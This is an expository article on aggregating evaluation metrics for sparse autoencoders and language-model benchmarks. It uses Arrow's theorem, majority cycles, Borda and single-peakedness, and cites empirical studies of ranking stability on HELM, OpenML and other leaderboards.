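Two faithfulness metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, did not correlate with the others. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and it was usually 0 because a little noise is enough to fail it. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to all but two of the methods. Saifullah and colleagues judge both unreliable for this use. Ranking is especially risky with such metrics because it can put methods with nearly equal scores a full place apart, and that place counts as much as one based on a large difference.

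Saifullah and colleagues found Occlusion the most reliable method overall, after also looking at sample explanations. In LATEC, Occlusion's mean rank for faithfulness on images was only 9.3 out of 17. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models, data and metrics. Even if those were the same, the mean ranks wouldn't be comparable, because each study ranked a different set of methods.

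Before trusting any averaged ranking, one can use the Friedman test to check whether the metrics share an order at all. If $\bar\rho$ is the mean Spearman correlation between $n$ metrics that rank $m$ candidates without ties, the test statistic is

$$(m-1)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho\bigr].$$

With four candidates, Friedman's statistic has to exceed 7.8 to rule out random rankings at the 5% level. Chanin found a mean correlation of 0.44 across 30 scores for four very different SAEs, which gives a statistic of 41. For the four Matryoshka variants, the mean correlation across 17 scores was 0.08, which gives only 6.8. Even 6.8 probably overstates the evidence that the four variants have a common order, because several of those scores are versions of the same test and so aren't independent votes.

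## Arrow's theorem and what it rules out

Every voting rule in the previous section has some defect. For example, Borda reverses A and B when C or D is added to the comparison, and plurality ignores everything below first place. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on rankings can avoid all such defects. With three or more candidates and two or more metrics, every rule of this kind breaks at least one of five mild-looking conditions.

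### A majority cycle

In the invented example, A beats each rival on three of the five metrics, so majority voting gives a clear order. It breaks down for three other invented dictionaries, X, Y and Z:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | X | Y | Z |
| Explanation score | Y | Z | X |
| Probing | Z | X | Y |

Dictionary X beats dictionary Y on fidelity and probing, Y beats dictionary Z on fidelity and the explanation score, and Z beats X on the explanation score and probing. Majority voting puts X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so whichever dictionary a researcher picks, another one beats it on two of the three metrics. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

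A cycle is a practical problem for a field that compares each new design with the current favourite. Suppose X is the favourite. Z beats it on two metrics, then Y beats Z on two, then someone retries X and finds that it beats Y on two. Three papers in a row could each report a real improvement on most metrics, and the field would have returned to X.

Cycles are fairly rare when the rankings are random. Three metrics can rank three dictionaries without ties in $6^3 = 216$ ways, and only 12 of those profiles produce a cycle under majority voting. The proof below shows why adding a special rule for those 12 cases doesn't fix majority voting.

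### The five conditions

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate Arrow's conditions for benchmarks, with metrics in the place of voters. For dictionaries, the conditions are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. Five metrics can rank four dictionaries without ties in $24^5$ ways, or about eight million.
- A complete and consistent order: the result ranks or ties every pair, and if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
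- Unanimity: if every metric ranks B above C, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two. Changing C's scores can't affect it.
- Non-dictatorship: no metric always gets its way. A metric is a dictator if the result puts one dictionary above another whenever that metric does, whatever the other metrics show.

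Strictly, independence is about changing a third candidate's scores while the list of candidates stays the same, not about adding or removing a candidate. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, connects the two by treating an absent candidate as one that every voter ranks last, which leaves the Borda order of the others unchanged.

Unrestricted domain may seem harder to justify than Arrow's other conditions, since four dictionaries that someone has already evaluated have only one profile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the philosopher Susan Hurley raised this objection about moral values, arguing that a person can come to rank the same options differently but a moral criterion can't. The objection has some force for a lab making a single choice, but much less for a leaderboard, because its designers fix the rule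 before anyone has trained the next dictionaries and don't know how the metrics will rank them. The designers may still know enough about the metrics to rule out some profiles. Gordienko and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to most benchmarks because their metrics don't produce every possible profile, and some restrictions of this kind are enough to escape the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two dictionaries. With only two candidates, majority voting meets all five conditions, because a cycle needs at least three.

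### Why the conditions conflict

The conflict is easiest to see for a rule that treats all metrics alike and all dictionaries alike. In the cycle above, X, Y and Z each rank first once, second once and last once, and renaming X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X only changes which metric gives which ranking. The rule therefore has to tie all three. But X beats Y on two of the three metrics, so by independence the rule has to tie any two dictionaries that split the metrics 2 to 1.

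Suppose a 2 to 1 split among three metrics counts as a tie. The first metric ranks X, Y, Z from top to bottom, the second ranks Y, X, Z, and the third ranks X, Z, Y. The metrics split 2 to 1 on X against Y and on Y against Z, so both pairs tie. A consistent order would then require X to tie with Z, but all three metrics rank X above Z, so that tie would break unanimity.

Giving some metrics more influence than others doesn't help unless one metric has all the influence. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) outlines the usual proof, which uses decisive groups of metrics. A group is decisive if the result ranks one dictionary above another whenever every metric in the group does. Unanimity makes the group of all metrics decisive, and the proof shows that any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves a decisive group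 of one, which is a dictator.

The proof first shows that a group of metrics that can decide one comparison against all the other metrics can decide every comparison. Suppose the group gets X above Y even when every other metric ranks Y above X. Let the group rank three dictionaries in the order X, Y, Z, and let the other metrics put Y first, with X and Z below it in any order. The combined ranking has X above Y by assumption and Y above Z because the metrics are unanimous, so it has X above Z. Since the other metrics can order X and Z either way, independence implies that the group always gets X above Z. Similar arguments cover every other pair.

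Next, suppose that fidelity and probing form a decisive group, and give the three metrics the rankings from the cycle. Fidelity and probing both rank X above Y, so the result does too. Z then has to go somewhere:

- If Z is above Y, probing has won that comparison against both other metrics.
- If Z is not above Y, then X is above Y and Y is at least level with Z, so X is above Z. Fidelity has won that comparison against both other metrics.

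Either way, one metric has decided a comparison against all the others, so it decides every comparison and is a dictator. The same argument applies to a larger group, with one half replacing fidelity, the other half replacing probing, and any metrics outside the group replacing the explanation score. Repeating the step shrinks the group until one metric is left.

This is why a special rule for the 12 cyclic profiles fails. If the rule resolves a cycle as X, Y, Z, it puts X above Z even though only fidelity ranks them that way. By independence, the rule must then put X above Z in every other profile where only fidelity does, including those where majority voting already gave a consistent ranking.

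Newer proofs reach Arrow's theorem in different ways. *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) starts from a rule that satisfies independence and a profile where no single voter controls the result. It shows that the rankings can be rearranged, without changing the result, until every voter disagrees with the result about the same pair, which breaks unanimity. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a simple procedure for finding a profile that leads any non-dictatorial rule into a contradiction. Someone who proposes a new way of combining rankings could therefore look for the profile where it fails.

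### What each method gives up

| Method | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Consistent order |
| Borda, plurality, Copeland, minimax, Kemeny | Independence |
| Ranking by one metric | Non-dictatorship |
| Pareto dominance | Complete order |

Copeland, minimax and Kemeny rely on pairwise majorities, which satisfy independence, but the rules violate it when they handle cycles. Copeland and minimax tie X, Y and Z in a cycle. If Z came last on every metric instead, each metric would still order X and Y as before, but both rules would put X ahead. Kemeny's rule finds three equally good orders for the cycle (X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y), each with four disagreements. Choosing any of them overrules a 2 to 1 majority that the rule would follow if there were no cycle.

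Common practice comes close to ranking by one metric, though few people would defend doing so. Comparing SAEs at equal L0 on a sparsity-fidelity plot ranks them by fidelity alone. Duplicate metrics can also create a dictator by accident. A majority vote over mean squared error, explained variance and the explanation score always reproduces the reconstruction ranking, whatever the explanation score is, because the first two metrics always agree.

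Pareto dominance leaves some pairs unranked, and calling those pairs ties doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example, A would tie with both B and C, although B is above C on every metric. One could accept such ties and require only that the strict comparisons be consistent. Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, there is then always a group of voters whose members each have a veto, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The result ranks X above Y if everyone in the group does, and never does so if anyone in the group ranks Y above X.

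If every metric has a veto, the ranking is Pareto dominance over all the metrics, and if only one has a veto, it is a dictatorship. Anyone who wants a partial ranking of this kind can therefore choose only which metrics get a veto. Giving a veto to fewer metrics settles more comparisons. If only loss recovered and disentanglement have one, the invented dictionaries are fully ranked in the order B, C, D, A.

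Giving up unanimity is also possible, but there is little point, because even ranking dictionaries alphabetically by name satisfies the other four conditions. The theorem does not apply to a composite index with fixed scales, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but such an index requires deciding how much gain on one metric offsets a given loss on another.

### How unstable real benchmarks are

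Arrow's theorem implies only that problems arise for some profile, which might never occur. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how large the problems are in practice. They treated a benchmark's tasks as voters and the AI models as candidates, and distinguished cardinal from ordinal benchmarks. Cardinal benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks. Ordinal benchmarks use only the models' ranks on each task, usually through the mean win rate, which gives the same order as Borda.

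In a small example, two models are tied across nine tasks with 10 pairwise wins each. When a new model joins, the first model beats it on six tasks and the second beats it on all nine, so the second now leads by 19 wins to 16.

Their measure of diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the ranking. For $n$ tasks and $m$ models, add up each model's ranks over all the tasks, and let $\Sigma$ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

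$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3 - m)}.$$

The diversity is 0 if all the tasks rank the models identically, and close to 1 if the rankings are random and there are many tasks. For the invented dictionaries, the rank totals are 11, 8, 14 and 17, which gives a diversity of 0.64. For the cycle of X, Y and Z, all three totals are 6, so the diversity is exactly 1.

Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move after a change that shouldn't matter. Zhang and Hardt report it in two ways, as the share of model pairs that switch order and as the largest move by any one model, divided by the largest move possible. For cardinal benchmarks, the change is to replace some of a task's labels with random ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels survives, a model with score $s$ on the task now gets

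$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)p,$$

where $p$ is the score for random labels. Since $p$ is the same for every model, the order on that task stays the same and the gaps shrink by a factor of $\alpha$. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the values of $\alpha$, one per task, that disturb the overall ranking most.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that switch | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (28 models) | 0.13 | 12% | 0.33 |
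| GLUE (87 models) | 0.16 | 11% | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (top 100 models) | 0.82 | 54% | 0.86 |

Across the seven cardinal benchmarks studied, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for switched pairs and 0.77 for the largest move.

These are worst cases. Shrinking the gaps on a task is the same as lowering its weight, and the search could lower a weight to 1% or less of its original value, which nearly removes the task. This is close to finding weights that put a given country first on the Better Life Index. A milder version is more worrying because, even when every task kept at least half of its labels, the search could switch the order of 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model 45% of the way along the ranking.

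For ordinal benchmarks, the test is much closer to Arrow's independence condition. Zhang and Hardt ranked the top 20% of the models by win rate, then looked for the set of weaker models that would change this ranking most when added. On more than half of the eleven ordinal benchmarks, at least one top model could move half the length of the ranking or more. In one test of image generators, adding weaker models reversed the order of 40% of the pairs. That benchmark has 26 models, so its top 20% is only about five models, and half the length of the ranking is two places.

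The correlation with diversity was weaker here, at 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt suggest this may be partly because they had to estimate missing scores. Their search is also approximate, so the true worst cases could be worse.

This trade-off is partly arithmetic. If every task ranks the models identically, no choice of weights and no extra model can change the order, so a benchmark with no diversity is always stable. Zhang and Hardt's plots include an artificial benchmark like this and another made of random scores, and these two extremes probably raise the correlations. The more informative result is that no real benchmark did clearly better than a mixture of the two would.

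A stable ranking is not evidence of a good benchmark, since copying one test ten times would also give a perfectly stable ranking. Duplicate metrics should be dropped before combining SAE scores, but this will often make the ranking less stable because the duplicates agreed by construction.

The correlations Chanin measured between SAE scores imply a diversity of about 0.54 for the four very different SAEs and 0.87 for the four Matryoshka variants. The second figure is higher than the Open LLM Leaderboard's, though much of it is probably noise. Both figures are imprecise because each group has only four candidates, but they suggest that a combined ranking of close variants will be very sensitive to which metrics are used and which other SAEs are included.

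### Whether independence is a reasonable demand

People propose weakening independence more often than any of the other four conditions. The main argument for keeping it is that it prevents spoilers. For example, suppose dictionary P is first on three of seven metrics and Q is first on the other four. If Q's designers add a variant that takes first place from Q on two of those four, P wins under plurality, although Q still beats P on four metrics.

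Maskin argues that the condition is stricter than necessary for that purpose, because a third candidate's position can indicate how far apart two others are. If nobody has a prior reason to expect any of the three to score higher than the others, the expected gap between X and Y is larger when Z falls between them than when it doesn't. For example, if the three scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between X and Y is 0.5 when Z is between them and 0.25 when it isn't.

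Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The result for X and Y may depend on how each voter orders them and on how many candidates each voter places between them. This still rules out plurality, because a spoiler that takes first place ranks above both rivals, not between them. It allows Borda, and Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that meets this condition and several others that almost every voting rule in use satisfies. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, which fits five metrics poorly, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to a finite number of voters by adding one more condition.

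The argument fits the invented example well, because C and D lie between A and B only on the two metrics where B leads. Someone who saw only the rankings would have good reason to think that A loses to B by wider margins than it wins. On this view, Borda is right to rank B first, and it is reasonable for the order to reverse when C and D are removed, because the rankings then contain less information.

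However, the argument depends on how the other candidates were chosen. The expected gap is larger only if the third candidate is equally likely to land in any position. That assumption fails when a paper includes several weaker variants of its own new design, the case Benavoli and colleagues warned about. The positions of those variants reflect the choice of baselines more than the size of any gap.

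Maskin's argument is also about voters, whose strength of preference is hard to measure. With SAEs, the evaluation directly measures how far A trails B on loss recovered, say by 0.04. The unknown is how much 0.04 matters, and the other candidates give only indirect evidence about that. Their range of scores can show whether 0.04 is a large gap among current designs. But if all designs score about the same on a metric, it may no longer be hard, or small gains on it may be difficult and valuable. Counting the candidates between A and B can't distinguish these cases.

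A benchmark can keep some of this information without letting each new dictionary change the order. Its designers could choose a fixed panel of reference dictionaries and score every candidate by how many of them it beats on each metric. With C and D as the panel, B gets 10 points and A gets 6, and later dictionaries can't change those scores. The choice of panel still matters, because if every dictionary on it beat both A and B on loss recovered and disentanglement, B would get no points for its advantages over A on those metrics.

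## Patterns of disagreement that still allow a coherent ranking

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but real metrics may disagree only in certain orderly ways. If so, majority voting on each pair always gives a consistent order and meets Arrow's other conditions.

### What a majority cycle needs

Suppose majority voting puts dictionary X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Any two majorities of the same metrics share at least one metric. Some metric therefore ranks X above Y and Y above Z, so its full ranking is X, Y, Z. By the same reasoning, some metric ranks them Y, Z, X and another ranks them Z, X, Y. Across these three rankings, each dictionary comes first once, second once and last once.

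A cycle is therefore impossible if, among any three dictionaries, there is one that no metric ranks first, one that no metric ranks second, or one that no metric ranks last. Amartya Sen proposed this condition, called value restriction, in 1966. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, explain that no weaker limit on the rankings is enough to rule out cycles. If an odd number of metrics can each produce any ranking from a list that violates value restriction, some combination of those rankings gives a cycle.

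Value restriction is hard to picture, so Gordienko and colleagues study three patterns that are easier to recognise in benchmarks.

- A profile is single-peaked if the candidates can stand on one line so that each metric has one best point and prefers candidates less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black described this pattern in 1948 for votes on quantities such as tax rates, where someone who wants 20% will normally prefer 40% to 70%. Of any three candidates on the line, the one between the other two never comes last.
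- A profile is group-separable if every set of candidates splits into two groups, and each metric puts the whole of one group above the whole of the other. The metrics can differ on which group comes out on top. When a set of three splits, one candidate is left on its own, and that candidate never comes second.
- A profile is distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of candidates. All the metrics then share one order, except perhaps for two neighbours that some of them swap. If one metric swapped one pair and another metric swapped a different pair, those two metrics would disagree about both pairs.

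The metrics' rankings of the invented dictionaries form a group-separable profile. Every metric puts A either above all of B, C and D or below all of them, and every metric puts B above both C and D. This guarantees a consistent majority order, which here is A, B, C, D.

The invented profile isn't single-peaked, though. In a single-peaked profile, only the two candidates at the ends of the line can come last on any metric, but three dictionaries come last in the example: D on sparsity and the explanation score, A on loss recovered and disentanglement, and C on probing. D leads C on probing by only 0.01, which is within the noise. If C and D swapped places on probing, the profile would be single-peaked along the line A, B, C, D.

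### Black's median result

With an odd number $n$ of metrics, a single-peaked profile always has a majority winner. When the metrics are sorted by where their favourite candidates lie on the line, the winner is $c$, the favourite of the middle metric, which is number $(n+1)/2$.

The middle metric and all the metrics after it have their top-ranked candidates at $c$ or further right. For any candidate $a$ to the left of $c$, moving from one of these top-ranked candidates towards $a$ reaches $c$ first, so each of these metrics ranks $c$ above $a$. These $(n+1)/2$ metrics are a majority. The same argument works in mirror image for any candidate to the right of $c$, so $c$ beats every other candidate.

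The rest of the ranking comes from repeating this step. Without $c$, the other candidates still lie on the same line and the profile is still single-peaked, so the median favourite among them beats all the others. Removing each winner in turn gives a ranking in which every candidate beats all those below it. Elkind and colleagues add that this majority ranking is itself single-peaked along the same line, although it may not match any single metric's ranking.

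In the invented example, suppose C and D have swapped places on probing. The five favourites are then A, A, A, B and B, and the median is A. But A's lead over B on probing is also just 0.01. If that lead were reversed, the favourites would be A, A, B, B and B, and B would win. The profile is single-peaked in both cases, which guarantees a consistent ranking, but a small change in scores can still change the winner.

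The odd number matters because an even number of metrics can produce inconsistent ties. Elkind and colleagues give a single-peaked example with four voters. Applied to dictionaries, two metrics rank them Q, P, R and two rank them R, Q, P. Q ties with R, and R ties with P, yet all four metrics put Q above P. The wins never form a cycle, but the ties can't be treated as equal places in a ranking. Treating differences within the noise as ties can have a similar effect by leaving an even number of votes on some pairs.

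An evaluator can weight the metrics by counting some rankings more than once. Gordienko and colleagues point out that a single-peaked or group-separable profile keeps that property when rankings are repeated, so the majority order stays consistent as long as the total number of votes is odd. The weights can still change the winner, which is now the weighted median.

### Evidence from language-model benchmarks

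Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in HELM, a framework that scores language models on several metrics. Their data cover 23 models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation on the 57 subjects of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Each subject gives one profile, in which the metrics are the voters.

They began with two failures. On the subject Formal Logic, three models form a majority cycle:

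| | Accuracy (higher is better) | Seconds (lower is better) | Bytes of output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, they searched 20 combinations of three metrics and every trio of models with complete scores, so cycles are easy to find, but a typical comparison may not contain one.

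Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On High School World History, Claude 3 Opus had the third-best average rank of 15 models across accuracy, time and length, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus to fifth, behind both. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus lost a place on time while Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 did not. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects.

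The main experiment used 83 sets of three to nine models, 23 chosen to resemble common comparisons and 60 drawn at random. Each set was combined with all 42 ways of choosing three or more metrics from six (four versions of accuracy, plus running time and output length). With 57 subjects, that makes 198,702 profiles. Ties were broken alphabetically, and other tie-breaking rules changed the overall shares very little.

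Majority voting gave a consistent order in 93.65% of the profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. All three patterns were also more common than in random rankings:

| | HELM | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 69% | 35% |
| Group-separable | 77% | 37% |
| Distance-restricted to degree 1 | 28% | 5% |

These figures owe a lot to the four accuracy metrics, which differ only in how much extra text or variation in formatting they allow in a correct answer. When Gordienko and colleagues sorted the three-metric profiles by type of metric, the results were very different:

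| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, the accuracy metrics are near-copies and usually outvote the third, so the majority order is consistent because it mostly follows a single ranking. One accuracy metric with two efficiency metrics is a better test of conflicting goals, and there the rankings show no more structure than random ones. For the same model sets, random rankings by three metrics are single-peaked 46% of the time, more often than the real rankings. The paper gives no matching random figure for consistent majorities, but its results for random rankings of three, five and nine models imply one between about 79%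 and 85%. The observed 80.84% is therefore roughly what chance would produce.

Conflicting metrics only sometimes disagree in an orderly way. Accuracy, time and length each ranked a different model first in 760 profiles, and 256 of these (34%) still fitted at least one of the three patterns. On the subject Human Aging, accuracy ranks GPT-4-1106-Preview first, time ranks GPT-3.5 first and length ranks GPT-4-0613 first. The profile is single-peaked with GPT-4-0613 in the middle, and that model beats each of the others by 2 to 1. But one of its two votes against GPT-3.5 comes from an average answer length of 1.000 bytes instead of 1.013, so a consistent majority can still rest on differences too small to matter.

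The patterns are rarer on OpenML and PMLB, two collections of datasets for testing classifiers. The OpenML data are the accuracy and timing results that Jansen and colleagues used for the GSD-front. The PMLB data cover six classifiers scored on accuracy and two kinds of robustness. The HELM row below uses accuracy, time and length.

| | Fits at least one pattern | Consistent majority order | Has a majority winner |
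|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (4,731 profiles) | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB (63 datasets) | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML (80 datasets) | 5% | 50% | 76% |

None of the OpenML profiles is single-peaked, and only four are group-separable. Half of the profiles still have a consistent majority order, which is possible because these patterns are sufficient but not necessary for consistency.

### A procedure that ends in a shortlist

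Gordienko and colleagues turn these results into a procedure for benchmark designers:

1. Turn each metric's scores into a ranking, and check whether the profile fits one of the three patterns. If it does, report the majority order.
2. If it doesn't, compute the majority result for every pair. If these results are consistent, report that order.
3. If they aren't, check whether one candidate still beats all the others.
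4. If none does, report the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Social choice theorists call this group the Smith set. Choose within it by whatever matters most for the application, such as accuracy.

On 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets with no majority winner, the last step gives a shortlist of fewer than all seven classifiers. In the invented example, dictionaries A and B tie once differences within the noise count as ties, and each still beats C and D. The shortlist is therefore A and B, the same two dictionaries as the Pareto front.

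The second step works on any profile, but checking for patterns first adds information about weights. Whether the majority order is consistent can depend on how much each metric counts, whereas a single-peaked or group-separable profile gives a consistent order under any weights that avoid ties. Elkind and colleagues describe a result showing that a profile must be value-restricted if it stays consistent however often each ranking is counted.

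Arrow's theorem still applies because the procedure must handle any profile. When a profile contains a cycle, the procedure violates independence, as Copeland's rule and minimax do. To avoid the theorem, a designer needs a reason to expect the pattern in future profiles, and checking the current scores can't provide one.

Gordienko and colleagues also recommend testing how easily the result changes. They took the HELM profiles with a consistent order on accuracy, time and length, and recomputed all three metrics on random resamples of the test questions. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the resamples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%, so naming a winner is safer than publishing a full ranking.

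### Sparsity as the line

SAEs of one architecture can be naturally ordered by L0, because a researcher can vary L0 and hold everything else fixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained each architecture at target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They didn't check the metrics for single-peakedness, so the argument here is an inference from the trends they report.

The explanation score tends to be best at low L0, probing and SCR at moderate L0, and loss recovered, RAVEL, TPP and absorption at high L0. These trends look single-peaked along L0, since a metric that improves steadily in one direction is single-peaked with its peak at one end. If they are, majority voting across the metrics will never produce a cycle among SAEs that differ only in L0, and the SAE at the median peak wins.

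For the five metrics of the invented example, sparsity and the explanation score would peak at the low end, loss recovered and disentanglement at the high end, and probing in between. Probing's peak is then the median, so the majority winner is the SAE with the best probing accuracy. Probing doesn't have to be more important than the other metrics for this to happen, as long as equal numbers of them peak on either side of it.

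The six ReLU dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained are a real example when compared on five metrics: sparsity, explanation score, probing, loss recovered and absorption. Probing accuracy is highest for the dictionary with an L0 of 378. That dictionary beats every sparser one on probing, loss recovered and absorption, and every denser one on probing, sparsity and explanation score. It therefore wins each comparison by 3 metrics to 2, even if probing accuracy has smaller peaks elsewhere. Only the order of the other five dictionaries depends on probing accuracy having a single peak.

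The median peak depends on which metrics are included. Adding mean squared error and explained variance to the five metrics puts four of the seven peaks at the high end, which moves the median there too. Four of the seven scores for which Karvonen and colleagues report trends also peak at a high L0, so a simple majority vote would select a high L0 instead of their recommended range of 50 to 150. They may be giving readability more than an equal share of the weight, or considering how much each score falls on either side of its peak, which majority voting ignores.

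### What could break the pattern

SAEs with different architectures can't be placed on a single line by L0, because two SAEs with the same L0 can have very different scores. Ghosh and colleagues compare four architectures at an L0 of roughly 80 to 107. JumpReLU and ReLU each come last on some score, so they would have to be at the two ends of any order that makes every score single-peaked. In the order JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU, six of the eight scores other than L0 are single-peaked, but the explanation score and TPP are not. Swapping BatchTopK and Matryoshka makes even fewer scores single-peaked.

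Both exceptions depend on gaps within the noise, so the true profile could be single-peaked. But BatchTopK's leads over JumpReLU on disentanglement and SCR are also within the noise, and reversing either would create a new exception. Nobody would have predicted this order of architectures beforehand, so there is no reason to expect a fifth architecture to fit into it.

Using two lines instead of one, such as L0 and dictionary size, doesn't guarantee a coherent ranking. Elkind and colleagues discuss a version of single-peakedness with several lines, where the condition applies only to candidates that lie in the same order on all of them. Every profile of up to four candidates meets it for some pair of lines, and every profile of up to 16 meets it for some set of three. These include profiles with majority cycles.

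Noise is a problem even within one architecture. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) shows that a single voter can break the pattern. If many voters rank four candidates a, b, c, d and many others rank them d, c, b, a, the profile is single-peaked. If one more voter ranks them a, b, d, c, the profile is no longer single-peaked, even though this ranking differs from the first group's only in the order of the last two candidates.

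Suppose probing ranks the six L0 values, from best to worst, as 160, 80, 320, 40, 640, 20, which is single-peaked. The ranking stays single-peaked if noise swaps 80 with 320, because they lie on opposite sides of the peak, or 160 with 80, because that only moves the peak. But if noise puts 20 above 40, the profile has a valley, because 40 scores lower than the values on both sides of it. False valleys are likely because probing scores fall in a narrow range and, as Chanin found, the default test is noisy. They don't necessarily produce a cycle, and a valley far from the median peak may not affect the winner.

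### A test

The published results allow a first test without training anything. Dividing Karvonen and colleagues' suite by architecture, dictionary size and language model gives 42 groups, and the SAEs within each group differ mainly in L0. In each group, we can order the SAEs by L0 and check whether each metric falls steadily on both sides of its peak. This test is demanding because the order is fixed in advance. Six candidates have 720 possible rankings, and only 32 are single-peaked along a given order, so a random metric would pass about 4% of the time. Sparsity passes automatically, so it shouldn't count as evidence.

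The suite can't distinguish real valleys from chance differences between training runs, because that requires several SAEs at each L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five training seeds per L0 on their artificial data, but the explanation score and RAVEL need a real language model. Training one architecture on Gemma-2-2B at six L0 values with five seeds each would produce 30 SAEs. Running all eight evaluations on a single consumer graphics card would take 110 minutes per SAE, based on Karvonen and colleagues' timings for dictionaries of 16,000 latents, or 55 hours for all 30, plus setup and training.

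A metric would break the pattern if it scored reliably lower at one L0 than at both a smaller and a larger one. If only a few metrics did so, the measures in the 2012 paper could be used to calculate how far the whole profile was from the nearest single-peaked one.

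## Whether different scores can be put on one scale

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A benchmark can avoid its impossibility result if the metrics disagree in an orderly way, but conflicting metrics often don't. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that giving the rule more information can also avoid it. A rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions if it uses the sizes of the scores and can compare a gain on one metric with a gain on another. SAE evaluations already provide the sizes. Whether comparisons between metrics make sense is harder to settle, and philosophers of science have debated a very similar question.

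### Why the sizes alone don't help

In Sen's version of the problem, each voter gives every candidate a number instead of a place in a ranking. For dictionaries, the numbers are the scores. The analyst decides which changes to the numbers are mere relabelling, like a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the combined ranking has to stay the same under those changes. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, explains what follows from each decision:

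| What can change freely | What the rule can compare across metrics | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Each metric's numbers, as long as their order stays the same | nothing | no |
| The zero and unit of each metric separately | nothing | no |
| The unit of each metric separately | percentage changes | only if no score can be negative |
| One zero and one unit, shared by all metrics | levels and differences | yes |
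| Nothing | everything | yes |

A rule that uses the sizes of the gaps but can't compare them across metrics still fails, because two scores carry very little information when the zero and the unit can be chosen freely. In the invented example, A and B recover 0.95 and 0.99 of the loss. Subtracting 0.95 and dividing by 0.04 turns these scores into 0 and 1, and a similar change does the same to any other pair of scores with B ahead. Independence allows the rule to use only A's and B's own scores, so all it can get from a metric is which of the two is ahead, which Arrow's rules already had. A third dictionary would give the gap a scale, as C and D do in min-max scaling, but using it breaks independence.

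### What would make two gains equal

Weighing A's lead of 0.02 on the explanation score against B's lead of 0.04 on loss recovered requires a conversion rate between the two metrics.

In one sense, the scores are easy to compare. Okasha notes that in this theory a statement is "meaningful", in a technical sense, if no permitted relabelling changes whether it is true. An explanation score of 0.86 is a share of correct answers, so rescaling it would change its meaning. The same is true of a loss recovered of 0.95. It is therefore meaningful to say that the first number is smaller than the second. Adding the two gives a rule that meets Arrow's conditions, but so does a sum that gives the explanation score ten times as much weight.

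Two scores can share a scale only if both measure something that matters to the same person. A gain of 0.02 on the explanation score means that the judge correctly classifies two more passages in every hundred. A gain of 0.04 on loss recovered means that prediction loss is 0.4 lower per token, if the model's loss is 2.0 normally and 12.0 with the activations set to zero. A team could call these gains equal if, for example, each saved it the same number of hours in finding a fault in the model. A team with a different task would get a different exchange rate. A rate that holds for everyone would need a common unit that doesn't depend on the task.

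### Scientific theories as candidates

Scientists face a similar problem when they choose between theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn named five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that no single algorithm for combining them is correct, because two scientists can weight them differently without either being irrational.

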